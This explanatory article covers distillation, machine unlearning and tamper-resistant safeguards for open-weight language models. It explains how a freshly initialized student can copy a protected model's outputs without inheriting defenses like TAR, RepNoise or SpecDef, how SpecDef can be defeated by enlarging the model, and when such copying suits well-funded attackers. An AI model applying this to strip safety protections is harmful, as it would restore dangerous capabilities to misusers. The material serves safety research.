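# Distillation into fresh networks: a way around tamper-resistant safeguards and a way to make unlearning last

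## What do distillation, unlearning and tamper resistance mean?

Distillation means training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the outputs are right. A student that starts with random weights learns the teacher's behavior without copying the teacher's weights.

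Copying a model's outputs into new weights can defeat one kind of AI safeguard and strengthen another. Researchers have tried to build protections into the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so that harmful retraining is slow or fails. A student can copy what the protected model does without inheriting the protection. Researchers have also tried to make models forget dangerous skills, but the skills returned after a little further training because traces of them remained in the weights. A student trained to copy the model after unlearning can lack those traces.

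### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to match the combined predictions of a large group of models, called an ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They also wrote that the idea had been held back because people tend to equate what a network has learned with its particular weights. They proposed treating that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which many different sets of weights could carry out.

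A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Hinton and colleagues raised it during distillation, which flattens the distribution and gives the smaller probabilities more influence on training. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided each set of logits has a mean of zero.

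During distillation both networks process the same text. At each position the training program compares the teacher's distribution $p$ with the student's distribution $q$, usually by the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It then adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller and leaves the teacher alone.

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", and the prompt "The cat lay on the". Suppose the teacher's logits are 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A student that has learned nothing yet might give each token one third, for a loss of 0.297. Some way into training it has reached 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sum looks like this:

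| Token | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | $p \ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

The total is never negative, although single terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. "Forward" means that each term is weighted by the teacher's probability. The loss is therefore large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is fairly likely under the teacher.

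At temperature 1, the slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits is $q_i - p_i$, which here is −0.20 for "mat", +0.05 for "sofa" and +0.15 for "moon". The next training step therefore pushes the logit for "mat" up and the other two down, "moon" three times as hard as "sofa".

### Logits or text

Someone without access to the teacher's logits can still train a student on text the teacher has written. The student then gets one sampled token per position as the right answer. If that token is "mat", the slopes become −0.50 for "mat" and +0.25 for both "sofa" and "moon", so they no longer distinguish "sofa" from "moon". The student can learn that difference only over many samples, in which "sofa" appears about twice as often as "moon". Sampled text therefore carries the same information with more noise. Hinton and colleagues noted that full distributions carry more information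 per training example and that the corrections vary less from one example to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses a similar 70/20/10 split to explain "dark knowledge", the field's nickname for this extra signal. The teacher's ranking of the wrong answers shows which of them are close to the right one.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute all its logits on any text, including unlabeled text. Customers of a closed model may receive only its written answers, but distillation is a concern there too. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, warns that outsiders can use distillation to extract a closed model's capabilities.

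### Where the student starts

The loss function does not determine the student's initial weights. They can be random, which makes the student a fresh network, or they can come from an existing pretrained model. For compression, the choice depends mostly on convenience and compute. It matters a great deal for safety, because a pretrained student may keep much of what it learned earlier even after distillation changes its outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of student and found that they could differ in how durable their forgetting was even when their outputs were nearly identical.

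The student doesn't have to be smaller than the teacher. Lee and colleagues mostly used students with the same design as the teacher, because they wanted to change the weights, not reduce running costs.

### Unlearning and untraining

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what should stay. The developer could instead retrain the model from scratch on data with the unwanted material removed, but this is very expensive for a large language model.

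"Unlearning" has an older meaning from privacy law. Under the "right to be forgotten", a person may ask a company to delete their data after a model has already trained on it. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this situation with 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A model first trains on all the authors and then has to forget some of them. The goal is to match a model that never trained on those authors. Here the forget set and the retain set are two parts of the training data.

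*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning and untraining are different problems, and proposes the name "untraining" for the older one. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set and $A$ the training procedure. Untraining aims at $A(D \setminus S)$, the model that training without the examples in $S$ would have produced. Unlearning aims at $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the unwanted behavior in the data, including those missing from the forget set.

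In their illustration, a training set contains many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies those two circles correctly, because it could learn from the many other circles, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it fails on every circle and every star.

The distinction affects how unlearning should be tested. A standard privacy test checks whether an outsider can tell that a given document was in the training data. A model could pass that test for every document in the forget set and still explain how to make a weapon, because it learned the same facts from other documents. The distillation work discussed here uses Triantafillou and colleagues' sense of unlearning. Its forget sets are examples of a capability and need not have been in the training data.

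### Three ways to unlearn

Lee and colleagues started from three existing methods, each of which adds a forget term to a retain term. The methods differ in how they alter the model on the kind of text it is meant to forget.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, runs ordinary training backward on the forget set and forward on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

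Both $L$ terms are cross-entropy losses, the average of $-\ln p$ for the token that comes next. Minimizing the whole expression lowers the probability of the correct continuation on forget text and raises it on retain text. The forget term falls without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, and the model can collapse if training goes on too long. The loss also doesn't determine which other tokens gain the probability that the correct token loses. In the toy example, pushing down "mat" could leave probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, which is a more confident prediction than the original. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) argues more generally that lowering the target token's probability does not guarantee a more uncertain model.

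Maximizing Entropy, or MaxEnt, fixes the destination. It pulls the model's prediction on forget text toward the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)\big] + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget term equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the prediction, so it reaches its minimum of zero when the prediction is uniform. For the toy distribution of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 it is 0.297. The untrained student above has the same loss, because both numbers measure the gap between the toy distribution and the uniform one. Distillation closes that gap by moving the student's uniform prediction toward the toy distribution, while MaxEnt moves the trained model's prediction toward uniform. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose this target in *A Closer Look at Machine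 Unlearning for Large Language Models* because a randomly initialized network predicts uniformly and contains nothing about the forget set. MaxEnt thus makes a trained model answer like a fresh network on forget text, but it doesn't ensure that the model's weights resemble a fresh network's.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's interior. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, at first under the name CUT, together with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) writes the loss as

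$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ stands for the activations of the model in training at token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for those of the original model, and $L_x$ for the number of tokens in the text. The letter $u$ now means a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. On forget text, every token's activations move toward the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little usable information. On retain text, the activations stay close to those of the original model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods. A student that trains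 on outputs never receives the scrambled activations as targets and is exposed only to their effect on the logits.

### Why open weights change the threat

A company that serves a closed model can add external filters, monitor for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models, because users can switch off external filters, nobody can monitor use centrally, and copies stay in circulation permanently. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

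Users can also change the model itself. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) define tampering as any modification of a model's weights or internal representations, whether malicious or just careless. The most common form is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo the safeguards. Casper and colleagues expect no safeguard to withstand enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards very laborious to remove.

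Researchers have measured that effort in training steps, tokens, computing time and money, and the choice of unit affects how impressive a result sounds. Casper and colleagues note that several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The result also depends on the attacker's skill, so Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings of each attack on each model and keep the most harmful outcome in which the model's score on a general knowledge test falls by no more than 10 percent. Without that limit, a model that agrees to every request but has lost its competence would count as dangerous.

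### Relearning attacks and the models to compare with

*TamperBench* mainly concerns models that refuse harmful requests. An unlearned model is supposed to be safe because it lacks the harmful capability, and testers usually check this with a relearning attack. They fine-tune the model on forget-type data and measure at intervals how much of the capability has returned. Fast recovery suggests that the capability was latent, meaning that the model did not show it but could regain it with little further training. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and testing with a single badly chosen rate can make a fragile model look robust. Lee and colleagues ran relearning attacks for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and reported the attacker's best result at each checkpoint.

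But a recovery curve means little on its own, because any model will learn a skill from enough examples, even a skill it never had. Lee and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model with two others. The reference model is the original, trained on both wanted and unwanted data, and serves as the starting point. The oracle model has the same design and was trained on the same data, minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. It represents perfect data filtering, the removal of unwanted material before pretraining. If an unlearned model relearns the capability no faster than the oracle learns it, then by this test the attacker gains nothing from the model's earlier training on the unwanted data.

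No oracle is available for a large commercial model. Training one costs as much as training the model again, and Yuan and colleagues point out that it is hard to find all the relevant text in so much data. Experimenters get around this by training small models on data they control completely. In one of Lee and colleagues' setups, Korean was the capability to forget, so the reference model was trained on English and Korean and the oracle only on English.

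Casper and colleagues list distillation, along with pruning and merging, among the modifications that can impair a model's safeguards, but tests of tamper resistance have concentrated on fine-tuning. Counting fine-tuning steps measures how much fine-tuning the protected weights can withstand, but an attacker who trains a fresh student never has to alter those weights.

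## How does distillation get round protections built into a model's weights?

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts from the weights its developer released. The developer can't choose the training data or stop the training, so a weight-level protection has to work through those initial weights, the only thing the developer can influence (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024, *Representation Noising*). TAR, RepNoise and SpecDef are attempts to find weights that work normally in use but respond badly to harmful training.

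### TAR and RepNoise

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, by rehearsing attacks in advance. They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program runs a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, measures how much of the harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. For weapons-related knowledge it makes 750 such adjustments. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

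$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and the two $\lambda$s balance resistance against usefulness. The retain term rewards good predictions on harmless text and keeps the activations on that text close to their earlier values.

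The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high cross-entropy loss for the attacker, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Rewarding high entropy, as MaxEnt does, eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Without any defense, the model answered 70.5 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing gives 25 percent. RMU lowered this to 31.2 percent, but 26 fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 64.9 percent. With TAR, the score was 28.1 percent before the attacks and 35.2 percent after them. TAR also lowered the score on general knowledge questions by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the biology, chemistry and cyber versions.

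Later tests were less favorable to TAR. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR-protected model at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, the model scored only 31 percent on the biology questions after 510 steps. At each of the other four, it passed 60 percent within about 130 steps on average.

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, is meant to remove the internal information an attack would use. It adjusts the weights so that harmful text produces activations resembling random noise. Two further loss terms make harmful continuations less likely and preserve performance on harmless text. The rationale is that harmful fine-tuning mostly exploits information the model already has. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found some support for this, since a simple classifier that read a model's activations was no better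 at recognizing harmful text after an attack than before it.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model's score on an automatic harmfulness measure rose from 0.05 to 0.74. The same attack raised the score of a RepNoise-protected version only to 0.12. The protection changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than 0.02. But higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, and so could harmful examples from a different dataset.

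RepNoise's protection depends closely on particular weights. In one check, the defense had no effect when the first ten layers were kept unchanged while applying RepNoise, and the harmfulness score after an attack was 0.72 or 0.73.

### Slowing down training with SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe these protections as attempts to control the convergence rate, or how many steps training needs to reach its goal. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the loss. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom. If $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, a learning rate of about $1/L$ avoids overshooting, so higher curvature forces smaller steps.

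For a smooth bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes has a guarantee of coming within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after $k$ steps, where

$$k \geq \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

The released weights are $\theta_0$, and $\theta_*$ are the weights the attacker wants to reach. The defender could therefore try to increase the distance between the two or the curvature $L$. A pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, so the defender has little room to increase the distance but can increase the curvature almost without limit.

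SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number $\alpha$, then inserts an extra layer after each of those layers to undo the added stretching.

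For example, a model with a single weight of 2 outputs $2x$. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, SpecDef replaces that weight with a weight of 20,000 followed by a weight of 0.0001, and the output is still $2x$. If the loss is half the squared error and the input is 1, the curvature for the original weight is 1, so a learning rate of 1 is safe. The curvature for the second new weight is $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, which lowers the safe learning rate to 2.5 billionths.

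Suppose the attacker needs to change another weight in the model, also with a curvature of 1. This weight would reach its target in one step at the old learning rate, but at the new rate it needs about 277 million steps to get halfway. A higher rate makes the steeply curved part overshoot further with each step, until the model stops working.

Practical fine-tuning uses more elaborate update rules than the toy case, so the experiments matter more. The researchers applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP biology knowledge unlearned, targeting the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. Without SpecDef, relearning attacks pushed the WMDP biology score above 60 percent within about 120 steps. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, training collapsed at every learning rate they tried, typically within 10 to 20 steps, and the score stayed near chance. Three optimizers designed to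 adapt to curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was high enough. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

The same paper proves that an informed attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the extra size needed grows only slowly as the defender raises $\alpha$. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed roughly 4 to 10 times as many weights, depending on the strength of the protection. The paper therefore recommends convergence-rate control for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a safeguard, but rules it out as a guarantee against determined attackers. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it slows all training from the protected weights.

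### Why a student escapes

An attacker only has to run a protected model to distill it, and every useful model has to allow that. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* (Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if nobody can modify a model, "an attacker may distill it into a new model they can modify". Three of the paper's four authors also worked on SpecDef. The paper proposes altering the teacher's logits so that they are less useful to a student.

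The mathematics shows where the protection drops out. With $p$ and $q$ again standing for the teacher's and the student's probabilities, the slope of the distillation loss at temperature 1 with respect to the student's weights $\phi$ is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = J_\phi^{\top}(q-p)$$

The matrix $J_\phi$ describes how each of the student's logits changes with each of the student's weights. The teacher's weights enter this expression only through $p$, so it includes neither the curvature of the loss around those weights nor the path that fine-tuning would take from them.

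SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so $p$ is the same with or without the protection, and a student receives the same corrections from the protected model as from the unprotected one. In the toy example, a student with a single weight only has to learn that the answer is $2x$, and it doesn't inherit the pair of weights 20,000 and 0.0001. Its curvature is 1, so it learns this in one step at a learning rate of 1, and later fine-tuning can change its weight just as easily.

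TAR and RepNoise change some of a model's outputs, and a student distilled from that model will copy those changes. If TAR has left the teacher unable to answer questions about dangerous biology, the student will be unable to answer them too. But resistance to fine-tuning depends on how the teacher's weights would react to further training, which the student isn't trained to match, so the student won't inherit that resistance.

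This works only if the student starts from different weights. A student initialized as a copy of the protected model starts at $\theta_0$, so its training runs into the same obstacles as any other fine-tuning.

The researchers who developed these protections left distillation out of the attacks they aimed to withstand. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers with the resources to train from scratch or distill, and listed distillation among the weaknesses SpecDef does not address.

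No published experiment seems to have distilled a model protected by TAR or a similar method and then measured how easily the student can be fine-tuned. The nine attacks in *TamperBench* all modify the model itself rather than distill it. The argument that distillation gets round TAR and RepNoise therefore rests on how distillation works. It is a strong argument, because Lee and colleagues showed in small models that a randomly initialized student can match a teacher's outputs almost perfectly, and nothing in the training transfers the teacher's weights. A direct test would still be useful, but it would need to compare students of a protected and an unprotected teacher with the same knowledge, because a student can also learn a harmful skill slowly if its teacher lacked that skill.

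### What a student can and cannot obtain

An unprotected copy is only as dangerous as the abilities it contains. Suppose a developer releases four versions of a model, all with the same weight-level protection, and Korean is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. The first version uses Korean freely, the second knows Korean but refuses to use it, the third has unlearned it, and the fourth was trained on data with no Korean. Someone then trains a fresh student on each version's logits, using a broad mix of text.

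| Version of the model | Its outputs where Korean is concerned | What the student can obtain | What the student cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Korean | Good predictions and fluent answers | Korean, in weights that accept ordinary fine-tuning | Korean words and facts that the copied outputs never involve |
| Refuses to use Korean | Refusals on request, with signs of the skill in other predictions | The habit of refusing, and part of the skill | The whole skill, if refusals are most of what it copies |
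| Has unlearned Korean | Uninformative predictions | The teacher's other abilities | Korean, and most of the hidden remnants of it |
| Never trained on Korean | The guesses of a model that has not read Korean | The teacher's other abilities | Any Korean, because the teacher has none |

Distillation defeats the protection most completely for skills that the model shows openly. These are also the skills that a developer has least reason to think are dangerous. Skills such as general ability in chemistry or programming are a risk because they have both harmless and harmful uses, and the protection was supposed to prevent people from adapting them to the harmful ones.

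Distillation's effect on refusal is harder to judge. Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. As Lee and colleagues note, such methods discourage a model from using an ability on common inputs but leave the ability intact. The ability can therefore still affect predictions on texts that don't trigger a refusal. How much of it a student learns should depend on how often predicting those texts involves it. The student will probably learn to refuse too, but without anything in its weights to stop later fine-tuning from removing that behavior.

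An unlearned skill leaves little in the teacher's outputs for a student to copy. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fresh students distilled from unlearned models also regained the skill more slowly than their teachers did. Someone who wants the student to know Korean, for example, has to train it on Korean text, just as they would if the teacher had never known Korean. Distillation still helps them, because the student has the teacher's general competence and can be trained at a normal pace. For dangerous knowledge, the difficulty is then finding good training material.

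### What copying costs

A fresh network has to learn everything, including grammar. Lee and colleagues describe the compute needed to train one from scratch as substantial even in their small experiments. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Running a teacher of the same size adds two more, so distillation on the same amount of text takes about a third more compute than pretraining did. The student may need fewer tokens because logits carry a richer signal, and a smaller student needs less compute, though it will usually be less capable. Either way, distillation takes compute on the scale of a pretraining run, while TAR's tests allowed the attacker only 500 steps by default.

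This gives the protections' inventors a reasonable defense of their assumptions. A group that can pay for pretraining could often train a model of its own, so distillation helps it mainly when the teacher has abilities that are hard to reproduce from public text. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of large campaigns that used many accounts to try to copy its models' reasoning, tool use and coding. These were attacks on a closed model, but they suggest which abilities copiers consider worth copying.

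It takes less compute to start from an existing base model that has no weight-level protection. That model already has language and general knowledge, so the copier can focus entirely on one valuable skill. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* similarly notes that customers who copy a closed model can concentrate a limited number of queries on a single ability. But the result depends heavily on the base model's existing knowledge. If the model lacks the facts behind an answer, a modest amount of training may teach it to imitate how such answers look without teaching it to get them right.

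A network can learn to imitate harmful text without gaining the knowledge that makes such text useful. *Representation Noising* includes a comparison with a randomly initialized network trained on the same 10,000 harmful examples used in the paper's attacks, which are too few to teach that knowledge. The random network still scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness, above the 0.72 to 0.74 of the real chat model after the same training.

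### When distillation is a realistic choice

For most current models, an attacker doesn't need to distill. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including one protected with TAR, and found that at least one simpler form of tampering worked on each while leaving most of the model's ability intact. SpecDef is harder to remove by ordinary fine-tuning, but exploiting its known weakness also takes less compute than a pretraining run. In the 360-million-weight test, the strongest protection raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds once the attacker had enlarged the model.

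Distillation becomes more attractive as other protections improve. It makes sense for someone with a large computing budget when a protected model withstands fine-tuning and has an ability that no unprotected model offers. State programs are the obvious candidates. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that a high training cost deters attackers with little skill or money but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. Smaller groups could also try it if they had a suitable base model and a narrow target.

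Distillation can also remove the protection without an attacker. A company that distilled a SpecDef-protected model to cut its running costs would end up with a student that anyone could fine-tune. If a protection blocks all fine-tuning, honest users have another reason to distill the model, because they could then adapt the student to their own work.

A copier can also use a different model as the teacher. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, used only harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded closed model to improve an open-weight model's performance on hazardous chemistry. This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

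The teacher in that study had safeguards on its outputs and its weights were not public, so the result doesn't test TAR, RepNoise or SpecDef. It does show that a model can pass on part of a dangerous ability through answers that its safeguards aren't designed to block. Protecting the weights of one open model doesn't stop a copier from distilling another model this way. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so a copier who finds one model too well protected will often have a comparable or stronger teacher available, although a closed one may provide only text.

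## Can an openly released model be made hard to distill?

Protection built into a model's weights doesn't stop distillation, because a student model copies only the outputs. Some researchers have tried to protect the outputs, so that the model answers as well as before but a student trained on its answers learns poorly. Most of this work concerns closed models, whose owners want to keep competitors from copying them. Open-weight models are harder to protect, because a copier can run them without the developer's software and inspect everything they compute.

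### The nasty teacher

The idea began with image classifiers, which produce scores for a fixed list of categories instead of for tokens. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced the "nasty teacher", a network trained to stay accurate while misleading its students. They first trained a normal network and froze it. Then they trained a second network to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nasty}} = L_{\text{CE}} - \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\tau\,\|\,p_\tau^{\text{normal}})$$

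The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{CE}}$ rewards the correct category. The other term is a distillation loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards disagreement with the normal network at temperature $\tau$. The small number $\omega$ balances the two. Because the first term keeps the correct category's score high, the two networks disagree mostly in their scores for the wrong categories. A normal network's output has one clear peak, while a nasty teacher might give high scores to both "bird" and "dog" for the same picture.

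On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the nasty teacher was 77.42 percent accurate and the normal one 77.44 percent. The student network ShuffleNetV2 reached 71.2 percent without a teacher, 74.2 percent with the normal teacher and 64.5 percent with the nasty one. A weaker student, MobileNetV2, reached 69.1 percent without a teacher but only 3.5 percent with the nasty one.

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) soon showed that a student could still recover much of the hidden information from the nasty teacher's logits.

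### Scrambling the ranking of the other tokens

*Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* applies a related idea to open-weight language models. An added loss term scrambles the order of the logits below the top one, while the rest of the training preserves the model's task performance. The model still ranks the right token first, but its ranking of the others no longer shows which are close to right.

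The paper compares the result with label smoothing, an ordinary training technique that needs no teacher. Label smoothing gives most of the probability to the correct token and divides the rest evenly. In the toy example of "mat", "sofa" and "moon", the three possible training targets might look like this:

| Training target | mat | sofa | moon | KL divergence of the original from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
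| Original teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| Scrambled teacher | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |

Label smoothing gives a student no information about "sofa" and "moon", while the scrambled teacher gives it wrong information. A student that copies the scrambled teacher perfectly therefore ends up further from the original than one that never had a teacher. The paper reports that real students distilled from a scrambled teacher also performed worse than those trained with label smoothing. A copier who gets that result would do better to ignore the teacher's logits and train on ordinary text.

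But label smoothing requires knowing the correct token. Ordinary text already contains it. For a hard chemistry question, the teacher may be the copier's only source for the answer, and a scrambled teacher that still performs well will give it. Scrambling can therefore remove the advantage of training on logits over text, but a copier can still train on the teacher's text.

### Changing the outputs after the model computes them

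Antidistillation sampling makes the text itself a worse teacher. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, designed it for closed models that write out their reasoning before answering. The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in, the proxy student, with weights $\theta_P$. It computes the direction $g$ in which a small change to those weights would most increase the proxy's loss on a task such as solving math problems. It then makes one copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task and one that is slightly better, and compares them on every possible next token $v$:

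$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\ln p(v;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \ln p(v;\,\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

This number is positive when the worse copy finds the token more likely than the better copy does. Training on such a token should push a student toward the worse copy. The program therefore chooses the teacher's next token with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(v) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\Big)$$

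The first part favors tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second part favors tokens that harm the student's training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90 to 89 percent lowered the student's from 65 to 56 percent. Raising the sampling temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same amount didn't lower the student's.

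The teacher's accuracy had to fall much further, to about 70 percent, before the student did worse than it had without distillation. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed to produce each answer, because both copies of the proxy, each about half the teacher's size, had to process the text too.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, protect logits instead of text. They describe what a student gains from logits as conditional mutual information, $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, where $X$ is the text so far, $Z$ the logits and $Y$ the correct next token. This measures how much the logits reveal about the text beyond what the correct token already reveals. If the logits showed only the correct token, this quantity would be zero and distillation would be no better than ordinary training on correct answers.

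One defense multiplies the teacher's logits by a trained matrix. Training keeps the correct token likely while changing the direction of the updates that a proxy student would receive. On the MATH benchmark of harder problems, the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8 to 50.4 percent. A student with 3 billion weights scored 49.4 percent when trained only on correct answers, 50.8 percent when also trained on the original logits, and 44.0 percent when also trained on the altered logits.

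The same student still benefited from the protected teacher on GSM8K. It scored 68.4 percent with correct answers alone, 73.1 percent with the original logits and 71.7 percent with the altered logits, so the defense removed less than a third of the gain.

### Training the resistance into the weights

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, change the teacher itself by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. They call this calibration. The training maximizes

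$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_C)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the original teacher and $\pi_C$ is a small proxy student. The first two terms reward correct answers and closeness to the original teacher. When $\eta$ is positive, the third term rewards text to which the proxy assigns low probability. A negative $\eta$ reverses this and makes the model a better teacher.

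The teacher, Google's Gemma-3-12B, scored 63.9 percent on a set of math problems before calibration and 64.9 percent afterward. A smaller Gemma model scored 41.3 percent before distillation, 49.5 percent after distillation from the original teacher and 16.5 percent after distillation from the calibrated one. Students often reached the right intermediate answer, then rechecked it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same partial solution, it kept the right answer 89 to 95 percent of the time.

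The damage also spread beyond the calibrated subject. After distillation from a teacher calibrated only on math, the small Gemma student's score on a test of everyday knowledge fell from 68.9 percent to 8.8 percent. The teacher could also get worse at other subjects. Qwen3-8B, calibrated only on math, scored 48.2 percent on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.5 percent for the original. A developer would have to calibrate on every ability it wants the teacher to keep.

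### What survives open release

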